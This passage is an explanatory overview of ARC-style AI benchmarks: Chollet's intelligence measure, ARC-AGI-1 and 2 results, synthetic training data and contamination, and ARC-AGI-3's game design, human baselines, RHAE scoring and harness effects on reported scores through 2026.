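*The KoLMogorov Test* (2025), a related test, requires code-writing models to produce short programs that output a given sequence, and measures both accuracy and compression. It includes a small programming language and a generator that produces matching pairs of programs and sequences for training and evaluation. A developer could use the same approach to prepare a model for SuperARC. The training data could cover every very short item, because there are only about two million binary sequences of 20 digits or fewer.

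The researchers propose to counter training on the test by making the sequences more complex. Because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, no system can master every sequence. However, a short program can print any 20-digit sequence digit by digit, which limits how complex the sequence can be, and the most complex sequences of that length have no pattern to find. Harder items with real patterns therefore have to be longer. BDM approaches ordinary entropy on long sequences, so the scoring is least reliable on the items that would be hardest to train for.

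## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: grid puzzles with hidden test sets

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are collections of puzzles in which a test-taker sees how a few coloured grids change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. François Chollet published the first collection in 2019 while working at Google, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs yearly contests based on the series. Like SuperARC, they require the test-taker to find the rule behind a few examples, but under Chollet's theory the shortest rule gets no special credit.

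*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) uses labelled points on a line to show that a system has to keep information that the shortest rule discards in order to prepare for surprises. The point −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, so one of the shortest rules that fits is "positive numbers are true". That rule mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores the earlier points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

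### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, since nobody is born knowing the game, but a chess program that plays well may be good at nothing else.

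In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over all the tasks in the range, of

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Value is how much the testers care about the task. The last three terms rely on Kolmogorov complexity, and each is a fraction of the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

- Priors are the part of that program that the system's initial state already supplies.
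- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training.
- Generalisation difficulty is the part still missing when someone has both the initial system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a value of 1.

| | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
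| System A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| System B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

Both systems would score 80% on an ordinary benchmark. By Chollet's measure, A is nine times as intelligent as B on this task, because B started with most of the solution. Coverage lowers a system's measured intelligence in two ways, by increasing the denominator and by reducing the generalisation difficulty.

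The ARC-AGI scores measure only skill. Nobody can calculate the other quantities in Chollet's definition of intelligence (prior knowledge, experience and generalization difficulty) exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, and nobody has estimated them for a model trained on trillions of words. Chollet tried to control them through the design of the puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule, comes with only a few examples, and requires no knowledge beyond what almost everyone has. If this works, a high score indicates efficient learning. But if developers can train a model on similar puzzles, they give it experience that the score doesn't account for, and a high score then shows only skill.

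The definition also leaves out computing time, energy and risk, which Chollet lists as possible additions. The ARC Prize Foundation partly makes up for this by publishing the cost per puzzle and limiting the hardware in its contests.

Chollet doesn't present this as the only correct definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that a test built on one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class rather than general intelligence.

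### Working out a rule

The following puzzle is invented, and smaller than most real ones. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is the background.

```
            Input        Output
Example 1   1 1 0 0      2 2 0 0
            1 0 0 0      2 0 0 0
            0 0 0 2      0 0 0 0
            0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0

Example 2   3 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
            0 0 4 4      0 0 3 3
            0 0 4 4      0 0 3 3
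            0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0

Test        0 0 0 6      ?
            7 7 0 6
            7 7 0 0
            7 0 0 0
```

Several rules fit the first example. Every 1 might turn into a 2, or the shape in the top left corner might survive and change colour. Neither rule explains the second example, which contains no 1s and in which the top left shape disappears. Both examples fit the rule that the shape with several cells takes the colour of the single cell, which then vanishes. But the test grid has no single cell, so the solver has to restate the rule in terms of size: the larger shape takes the colour of the smaller one, which then vanishes. The answer is the five-cell shape in colour 6 on an empty background.

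Solving this requires seeing adjacent cells of one colour as an object and comparing sizes. These are core knowledge priors, basic notions that children typically acquire before the age of four. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) lists the four kinds that the puzzles draw on: objects, goal-directed agents, numbers and simple geometry. In one real puzzle, the solver has to draw a cyan diamond symmetrically around each red line.

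ARC grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. A puzzle usually includes about three examples. The solver gets two attempts at each test grid, and an answer with even one wrong cell is marked wrong.

Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles take one or two steps of reasoning. ARC-AGI-2 has more puzzles in which each step depends on the result of the previous one, or in which a symbol's meaning depends on its context. Its designers also tried to make the rules hard to find by brute-force search.

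### The hidden sets and the human baseline

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | November 2019 | March 2025 |
| Public training puzzles | 400 | 1,000 |
| Public evaluation puzzles | 400 | 120 |
| Semi-private puzzles | 100 | 120 |
| Fully private puzzles | 100 | 120 |

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) explains that the organisers split ARC-AGI-1's 200 hidden puzzles into a semi-private and a fully private set in 2024. Contest entries run offline on the organisers' hardware, so the fully private puzzles never leave it.

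The average person scores lower than the 100% that published comparisons often give for human performance. Two people who attempted ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. The blog post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that they were probably not representative. It cites a study in which 1,729 people recruited online averaged 76% on the public training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, 100% means at least two people solved each puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues give the average test-taker's score as 60%.

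### Results from 2020 to 2025

The program that won the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced all of a puzzle's examples. Like the 960-line program that passed IQ tests, it relied on useful rules that a person had listed in advance.

This approach can take very little compute. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a more recent search program that uses no neural network. It solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each.

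The record on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest, according to ARC Prize (2024). The leading teams used test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on each new puzzle. If a puzzle has three worked examples, the system can hide one and practise predicting it from the other two. Hiding each example in turn gives three exercises, and rotating and reflecting the grids gives eight versions of each, or 24 in all. Swapping colours produces many more.

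*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes how the ARChitects team used the method to reach 53.5%. After training on the examples, their model generated several likely answers for the test grid. The system then reoriented the puzzle in various ways and favored answers that the model rated as likely in every orientation.

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 88% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private puzzles, at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. The model reasoned at length before answering, and ARC Prize ran it with a setting for generating several chains of reasoning in parallel, a technique that chooses an answer by vote or consensus. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues attribute much of the saving to running fewer chains in parallel.

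ARC-AGI-2 temporarily restored the gap between people and machines. NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest with 24.03%, and the ARChitects came second with 16.53%. Vahdati and colleagues found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 for every type of system, which they interpret as a fundamental weakness in combining several steps of reasoning. Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% by February 2026, but at $13.62 per puzzle, and Vahdati and colleagues asked whether heavy computation was hiding the weakness.

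Some very small systems also did better than their size would suggest. Chollet and colleagues highlight CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters that starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2's. Training on other data can't explain these results because there was none, although the network's design may have helped.

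### The December 2026 results

The 2026 contest offered prizes for reaching 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. Entries had to run on four mid-range graphics processors without internet access and finish all 240 hidden puzzles in 12 hours, an average of three minutes per puzzle. The 2025 winner had scored 24.03% under the same limits.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, equivalent to 109.5 of the 120 private puzzles. Fractions are possible because some puzzles have more than one test grid and each correct grid earns credit.

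These results show that high scores do not require heavy computation. Systems on a small fixed budget now score higher than Gemini 3 Deep Think did in February, and much higher than the average person in the ARC-AGI-2 study. Whatever caused scores to drop from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 was not a lasting limit on systems of this kind.

A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, which despite its name uses the semi-private puzzles, so the model had not seen the answers. Its developers did not start with an existing language model, which rules out help from general web text, but the model could still have practised on any number of ARC-style puzzles.

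*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Vakde, describes one way to train such a model. A small network starts from random values and trains on the public training puzzles and the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles, but not the evaluation puzzles' answers. It also learns a separate set of numbers for each puzzle, so it can use what the puzzles have in common without confusing their rules. After 90 minutes on a single graphics card, it scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set. It reached only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, so 35.69% is a large advance for a model trained from scratch.

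### How the leading systems work

The 2025 winner produced answer grids directly. Many of the strongest systems in 2026 instead write a program for each puzzle, which they can check against the examples. A program that turns every example input into the right output is probably correct, but it can still fail on the test grid, as the rule about the single cell would in the invented puzzle.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. The system runs several copies of an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, as independent agents. Each agent writes candidate programs in its own workspace and tests them on the examples. A later stage inspects the agents' solutions and revises the answer grids.

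Much of the work went into fitting the model onto the contest's hardware. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next consists of many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Frieder removed some experts and stored the rest at lower precision, then trained the reduced model to imitate the original. A second, smaller model speeds up generation by drafting text for the main model to check. One submission also used reinforcement learning on recordings of the agents at work. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score.

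Nguyen and Trinh used the same language model and hardware, also with a tool for checking programs, and scored 56.67. Both systems began with whatever coverage of ARC puzzles the model already had, so the 30-point difference must come from the surrounding software, the compression and any further training.

Their work with a different model, Qwen3.8-27B, separates these factors better. They raised its score from 26.81 to 44.03 by training it on 1,036 of its own correct solutions and rebuilding the procedure for using it. The new procedure limited how long the model could think, gave every test grid a long first attempt before any second attempt, and checked programs against the examples. Nguyen and Trinh attribute most of the gain to the procedure, not the training.

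A procedure tuned to one kind of puzzle may not help elsewhere. Poetiq, whose harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score in 2025, faced this objection. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the company replied that its ARC solver is specialised but that the larger system behind it is general.

### How developers can cover puzzles they have never seen

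Each hidden puzzle has its own rule, but the rules combine a limited set of operations, such as moving, counting, recolouring, reflecting or completing objects. The public training puzzles introduce all the core knowledge that the hidden ones require. A developer can therefore sample the format densely by training a model on a great many combinations of these operations.

The simplest method is to make more examples of known rules. The RE-ARC tool has a generator for each of ARC-AGI-1's 400 public training puzzles and can produce endless variations on them. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) used it to create 8,000 puzzles. Two small models attempted some of these with written guidance, and their successful attempts became training material, 1,256 from one model and 2,281 from the other.

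Inventing new rules takes more work, but language models can do much of it. In the BARC project, a language model received a few programs that generate puzzles and wrote new programs in the same style. NVARC trained its winning 2025 entry on 3.26 million samples, many of them variations on puzzles it had generated.

Nguyen and Trinh built their own puzzle generator without a language model. Its first version combines 50 ways of choosing an object, 48 operations on its shape, 27 ways of drawing the result and two definitions of when cells touch, for a total of 129,600 possible programs. With a larger second version, they assembled 12,000 rules that all behave differently and almost 96,000 puzzles. They checked the rules' original puzzles against earlier collections and found no copies.

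However, these synthetic puzzles showed no sign of helping. NVARC's released model averaged 28.96 on the semi-private set. Further training on 1,920 real ARC puzzles raised the average to 31.72, but a version trained on the real puzzles and all the synthetic ones scored 28.61. Repeated runs of the same system typically differ by about two points, so the synthetic puzzles may have done no harm.

One likely reason is that the synthetic puzzles did not resemble ARC closely enough. The output grid has the same dimensions as the input in 69.8% of pairs in the public evaluation set, but in only 10.2% of pairs in the synthetic set. The synthetic inputs were also about twice as large and always had six colours. Another possible reason is that the model had already trained on millions of samples, so more may have added little. Dense sampling therefore depends on the kind of practice puzzles as well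 as their number, and matching the style of the public puzzles matters because the hidden ones share it.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this practice went into the large commercial models, or into open models such as Qwen. The 2026 scores show that the systems can solve puzzles they have never seen. Applying Chollet's formula would also require knowing how different those puzzles were from the ones the models had practised on, which the scores don't show.

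### What Gemini's colour code proves

The best-known direct evidence of training-data coverage is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colours, green for 3 and magenta for 6, although its prompt did not mention them. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence or to come from another common scheme. In the standard colour codes for terminal text, for example, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

The model must have learned the colour scheme in training, but it could have done so from ordinary web pages, because the scheme appears in the public puzzles and in years of papers, code and discussion about them. Its knowledge of the scheme therefore doesn't show that any hidden puzzle leaked or that Google trained it on generated puzzles. Knowing that 3 means green also doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule, which the model still had to find.

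Testers could measure how much familiarity with the format helps by giving a model the same hidden puzzles twice, once with the usual digits and once with letters or unfamiliar symbols instead. The rules would be identical, so a much lower score on the second version would suggest that the model relies on the format. A small drop would not rule out training-data coverage, because a model that had practised on thousands of similar rules could apply them whatever the symbols.

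ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) announced that 2026 would be the last year for a contest on these puzzles. The foundation has moved on to ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with games without instructions.

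## ARC-AGI-3: how games without instructions are built and scored

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Unlike ARC-AGI-2, which shows the solver worked examples of each puzzle's rule, it makes the player find out what a small video game is about by playing it. The score depends on how many moves this takes, compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. The Foundation wanted to test abilities that static puzzles barely test, such as looking for information, working out what to aim for and planning a long series of moves. Leading models scored below 1% at release. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.9% for one model and harness six months later.

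### What the player sees and can do

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. After each move the screen changes, sometimes with a short animation, and then nothing happens until the player moves again, so quick reactions don't help. ARC Prize's developer documentation lists seven moves: four directions, a key whose effect varies by game, undo, and a click on any cell. Each game uses some of these. The player can also restart the current level, which counts as a move, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

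A game with only direction keys gives the player four options per turn, while a game with only clicks gives 4,096 (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025, *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*). Players know which kinds of move are available, but not which cells respond to a click.

The instructions to a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and then explain how to reply but not what winning involves. The only confirmation of success is that the next level starts. The games' names are four-character codes, because a descriptive name could give away the goal.

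The Foundation gave human testers and models the same information in different forms. A person sees coloured shapes, while a language model usually reads a table of numbers. To test how much this matters, *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five public games using short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the hidden games at release, finished every level of the text versions. The comparison is inexact, because some of the original puzzles are spatial and the hidden games differ from the public ones. Still, the result suggests that trouble reading the grid accounts for part of the low scores, although the Foundation intended the difficulty to lie in reasoning.

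### Playing ls20

In the public game ls20, the player moves around a map with the four direction keys. A newcomer who presses a key sees a shape move and a bar on the screen shorten. The bar shows how many steps remain before the level restarts.

Rudakov and colleagues describe the early levels of the 2025 preview version. Level 1 contains an exit that won't open and an object that changes the shape of a "key". The player has to use this object until the key matches the exit, then go to the exit. Level 2 adds items that refill the step counter. In level 3, the key's colour must also match. By level 8, the player can see only part of the map. "Key" and "exit" are the researchers' words, and a new player has to work out what the coloured shapes do.

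Each level relies on rules introduced in earlier ones, so an agent that finishes level 1 without understanding the matching rule will probably get stuck later. The games released by then were also deterministic. The same move in the same situation always had the same result, so a player could test a guess with a single move.

### Hidden games that differ from the public ones

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. Hidden games outnumber public ones by more than four to one, roughly the reverse of the ratio in ARC-AGI-2.

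To counter dense sampling, the Foundation also made the hidden games different in kind, with little overlap in how they work. But all 135 games use the same grid and controls, and each has levels that get harder. ARC Prize has also published their engine, with instructions for writing new games, so developers can still produce practice material in the right format.

The Foundation's documents conflict on which games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the hidden games as much harder for both people and machines, but ARC Prize's later testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. This matters because ARC Prize treats a shrinking gap between public and semi-private scores as a possible sign that the semi-private set has leaked. That makes sense if public scores are normally higher. But in the policy, ARC Prize expects semi-private scores to be higher on ARC-AGI-3,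 in which case a leak would widen the gap.

The designers let games assume only core knowledge priors, as in the earlier puzzles, though the priors now include intuitive physics such as gravity and bouncing. Games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real things, and they don't rely on conventions such as green for "go".

Conventions of video games are harder to exclude. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) includes an automatic analysis of the opening screen of r11l, a public game played with clicks. Much of the analysis relies on geometry. A disc lies halfway between two diamonds and is joined to each by a line, so moving either diamond should move the disc. A dotted ring surrounds an empty space exactly the size of the disc and is probably the goal. The analysis also gives a 75% chance that a white bar shows the number of moves left. Anyone who has played video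 games would guess the same, and a model can learn this convention from text about games.

### How different is different enough?

Each new game had to differ from the others in the collection as well as from existing video games. To check this, the Foundation considered programs that solve the games. If L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of separate solutions to two games, and L₁₂ is the length of one program that solves both, the games are probably too alike when

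L₁₂ ≤ ½ (L₁ + L₂)

The idea, which is related to Kolmogorov complexity, is that two games have a lot in common if a solution to one shortens the solution to the other.

However, the threshold is very lenient. If two games have 500-line solutions that share 400 lines, a combined program needs those 400 lines plus 100 more for each game, or 600 in total. That exceeds the limit of 500, so the pair passes even though the solutions are 80% the same.

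The check can become impossible to fail when two games' solutions differ in length. Suppose the shortest programs that solve each game have 300 and 500 lines. The games would fail the check only if a single program of 400 lines or fewer solved both. But that program would also solve the second game, so 500 lines could not have been its shortest solution. If the separate programs are already as short as possible, only games with equally long solutions can fail, and only if one program of that length solves both. Real programs are rarely the shortest possible, so the check may catch more pairs in practice, but it is better at finding near duplicates than games that share most of their ideas.

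It also compares games only with each other, so a game can be unlike the other 134 and still resemble something a model was trained on.

### Limits on lucky wins

Random play could solve some levels in the 2025 preview. Rudakov and colleagues found that an agent choosing moves at random solved six levels across the three private games, with 4,000 moves per game. An agent built on GPT-4.1 solved five. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) acknowledged that brute force could beat a few of the game designs without reasoning.

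For the full release, the Foundation ran random agents for up to a million moves and required that they beat no level after the first. It also mapped the games as networks of possible states linked by moves. The designers can use such a map to calculate or bound the chance that random play wins. They limited that chance to 1 in 10,000 per level.

The first level of ls20 is far above this limit, at exactly 1 in 355. The designers tolerate some lucky wins on first levels, which serve as tutorials, and the scoring gives those levels the least weight.

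### What "100% solvable by humans" means

The Foundation tested candidate games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes and covered about nine games. Participants got one attempt at each game, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes and a hard limit of 30. They received $115 to $140 for taking part, plus $5 for each game they finished. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants.

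About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. The statement "Humans score 100%" in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is based on this rule, so it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every game.

In the published results for the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) produced complete solutions. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half the players finished.

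The two-person rule can also let very hard games through. If each tester has a 10% chance of finishing a game, the chance that at least two out of ten do so is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.26

A game that only one person in ten can finish would have about a one-in-four chance of qualifying after a single round of testing. Designers could also revise a rejected game and test it again.

However, the success rate probably understates what people could do if they kept trying. Across all the candidate games, the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, while the median successful one lasted 8.1. Many people who failed gave up long before the time limit, perhaps because a $5 bonus was not worth the effort.

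### From moves to a score

Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"), compares the number of moves an agent makes on each level with a human baseline. The Foundation sets the baseline at the median number of moves among people who completed the level. If an even number of people completed it, the Foundation uses the higher of the two middle counts.

If h is the baseline and a is the agent's number of moves, the score for a completed level is

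S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An unfinished level scores zero. The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. It also has an upper limit that depends on how many levels the agent completed. For an agent that completes the first k of n levels,

game score = min(A, B)

A = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

B = (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

RHAE is the plain average of the game scores.

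Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 moves. An agent completes three levels in 10, 20 and 40 moves and then gets stuck.

| Level | Weight | Moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 4 | unfinished | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | unfinished | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | 1.6875 |

Dividing 1.6875 by 15 gives 11.25%. This is below the upper limit of 6/15, or 40%, so the limit doesn't change the result. Real games are longer. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, an average of just over seven per game.

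### The cap on fast levels

*ARC-AGI-3* gives two different maximum scores for a level. Its text sets the maximum at 115%, but its formula caps h/a at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows up to 132.25%. ARC Prize's current rules match the text. According to *OPINE-World* (2026), the official scorecards square the ratio first and then cap the result at 1.15, so an agent that needs eight moves against a baseline of 10 scores 115%.

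The cap prevents a shortcut on one level from dominating the average. Because a level's score can exceed 1, an agent can make up for a slightly slow level by being faster on another. In the five-level game, an agent that takes 11 moves on level 4 and 9 on level 5 still scores 100% if it matches the baseline elsewhere. *Witness* (2026) points out that extra speed can never make up for an unsolved level, because the game score has an upper limit.

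An agent reaches the cap by using about 7% fewer moves than the baseline, so moderately and extremely efficient agents get the same RHAE score. *Tycho* (2026) reports that one version of its agent reached the cap on 138 of the 166 public levels it completed.

ARC Prize raised the cap from 1 to 1.15 on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). Under the old cap, a player who was much faster than the baseline on every level but one could not reach 100%. On the same day, ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median. It had found a level where an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest route, so a very fast baseline partly measured luck. Together the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

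### Who sets the human baseline

The median covers only people who completed the level, so the baselines for later levels come from the more capable or persistent players, and sometimes from very few of them. Only two people finished the last level of sp80, so under the median rule its baseline is the slower player's result.

An average person would score well below 100%. Of the ten people who played ft09, which has six levels, four finished and the others completed three, two, two, one, zero and zero levels. Even if everyone had matched or beaten the baseline on each level they completed, the upper limit for unfinished games would have kept their average score at or below 46%. *momom2's shortform* estimates a human average of 40% to 80% from the Foundation's charts and accuses the Foundation of choosing its measure to guarantee high human scores.

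The baseline is easier to beat because the study paid participants a bonus for finishing, regardless of how many moves they used. Some restarted levels to improve their efficiency, but participants had little reason not to click on an object they were curious about. AI developers know that every move lowers the score and can design or train their agents to use fewer.

### Why efficiency is squared

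RHAE adapts a measure from robot navigation that combines whether the robot reaches its destination with how long its route is. The Foundation added the square because it considered half credit too generous for an agent that needs twice as many moves as a person. Without squaring, the agent in the worked example would score 18.3%.

Squaring can reverse a ranking. In the same five-level game, suppose agent A completes each level in 20 moves, while agent B completes each of the first three in 10 and never solves the others. A scores 25% and B scores 40%. Without squaring, A would lead by 50% to 40%. A worked out the whole game slowly, while B learned only the easier part but did so efficiently. Which is the better learner depends on what the testers care about, so the number of completed levels is worth reporting alongside RHAE.

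momom2 objects that squaring makes the score informative only near human performance. An agent that completes everything with ten times the human number of moves gets 1%, and one that solves nothing gets zero, although they have very different abilities. If the aim is to detect when machines match people, as the Foundation intends, this loss is tolerable. It matters more to anyone using RHAE to track early progress.

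To save money, the Foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible because a level completed that slowly would score at most 4%. But levels unlock in order, so an agent stopped on level 2 also loses the chance to do well on levels 3 to 6.

### Moves count, thinking does not

The measure counts only moves that reach the game, not reasoning, tool calls or discarded plans. The Foundation chose it because it applies equally to people and machines and penalises blind trial and error.

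People's thinking was not counted either, but they had only 20 or 30 minutes and no computer. An agent that can run code may build a copy of the game from its observations, try thousands of sequences of moves in the copy and play only the best one in the real game. Because the games are deterministic, a correct copy predicts the real game perfectly. RHAE therefore measures how much an agent needs to interact with a game, regardless of how much computation it uses to plan its moves.

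Counting moves brings ARC-AGI-3 closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than the earlier puzzles were, because it measures the experience a system gains during the test. It doesn't measure experience from before the test, so if an agent has practised on thousands of invented games and needs fewer moves to recognise a step counter or a matching puzzle, this will count as more efficient learning under RHAE. The Foundation tries to keep systems prepared specifically for ARC-AGI-3 off its official leaderboard, but it can't check closed models for such practice.

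## ARC-AGI-3: how scores rose from under 1% to 100% in 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of any language model (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November. Part of the rise is due to the different harnesses used for the two results.

ARC Prize now tests leading models on the semi-private games with two harnesses, defined in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Standard harness is the same for every company, and in it a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features of the company's own programming interface to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

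| Date | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

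Karten reports the June figure in *Continual Harness*, and it was the best verified score at the end of that month. The Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal's account of the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. Claude Fable 5.2 led in the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra led with the adapter, so which model ranks first also depends on the harness.

ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list of scores, gives one score per model without naming the harness used. Its 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is almost certainly an adapter score, since the model got 81.2% in the other harness. The list's scores for GPT-5.6 Sol (7.8%) and GPT-6 Astra (99.9%) also come from different harnesses, so they shouldn't be compared directly. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage made this mistake. In the same harness, the rise is from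 7.8% to 62.7%.

Only the strongest models have saturated the test. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

### How models failed in the spring

In May, ARC Prize studied 160 replays and reasoning records of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 playing the public games. The models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively, on the semi-private games. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and a person checked their findings. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

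The most frequent failure was to identify what a move did but not how to use it to solve the game. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and then dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By move 4, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket, and by move 6 it had seen another key dip it. It never combined the two actions, and scored 0%.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, in which the player has to match a key to an exit, as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. In other runs, models referred to Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. Familiarity with other games lowered scores because the models wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply.

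Some models won a level despite misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 moves, but it misinterpreted a click as teleporting its character. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

Opus settled quickly on a theory, often a wrong one, while GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities but didn't commit to any. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then went back to guessing Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is less direct because the model did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize had to run it again in a mode that asked for explanations.

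### What the harness let a model remember

OpenAI looked for another explanation when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the model's confusion to the official harness, which worked roughly as follows:

1. The model received the current screen and a record of earlier moves, with brief notes.
2. It reasoned privately and chose a move.
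3. The harness played the move and discarded the private reasoning.
4. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages.

The third step meant that the model had to reinterpret the game before every move, because it could see its past moves but not the plan behind them. The fourth step then removed the early moves too. A screen of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold at most about 42 screens. By its hundredth move, a model would no longer have had any record of its first experiments with the controls.

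OpenAI changed two settings. "Retained reasoning" kept the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and "compaction" replaced old material with a summary when the conversation grew too long. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex.

On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. It generated less reasoning before each move because it no longer had to start again. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had passed the first level in the official harness. OpenAI did not publish separate scores for the two settings, so their individual effects are unknown. OpenAI estimated from the Foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

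Memory loss may also explain some of the failures ARC Prize found in May. A model that loses its reasoning after every move is likely to reopen questions it has already considered, as GPT-5.5 did in ar25. Memory loss is a less convincing explanation for Opus 4.7's mistakes, since Opus kept the same wrong theory for many moves.

### Harnesses built to play the games

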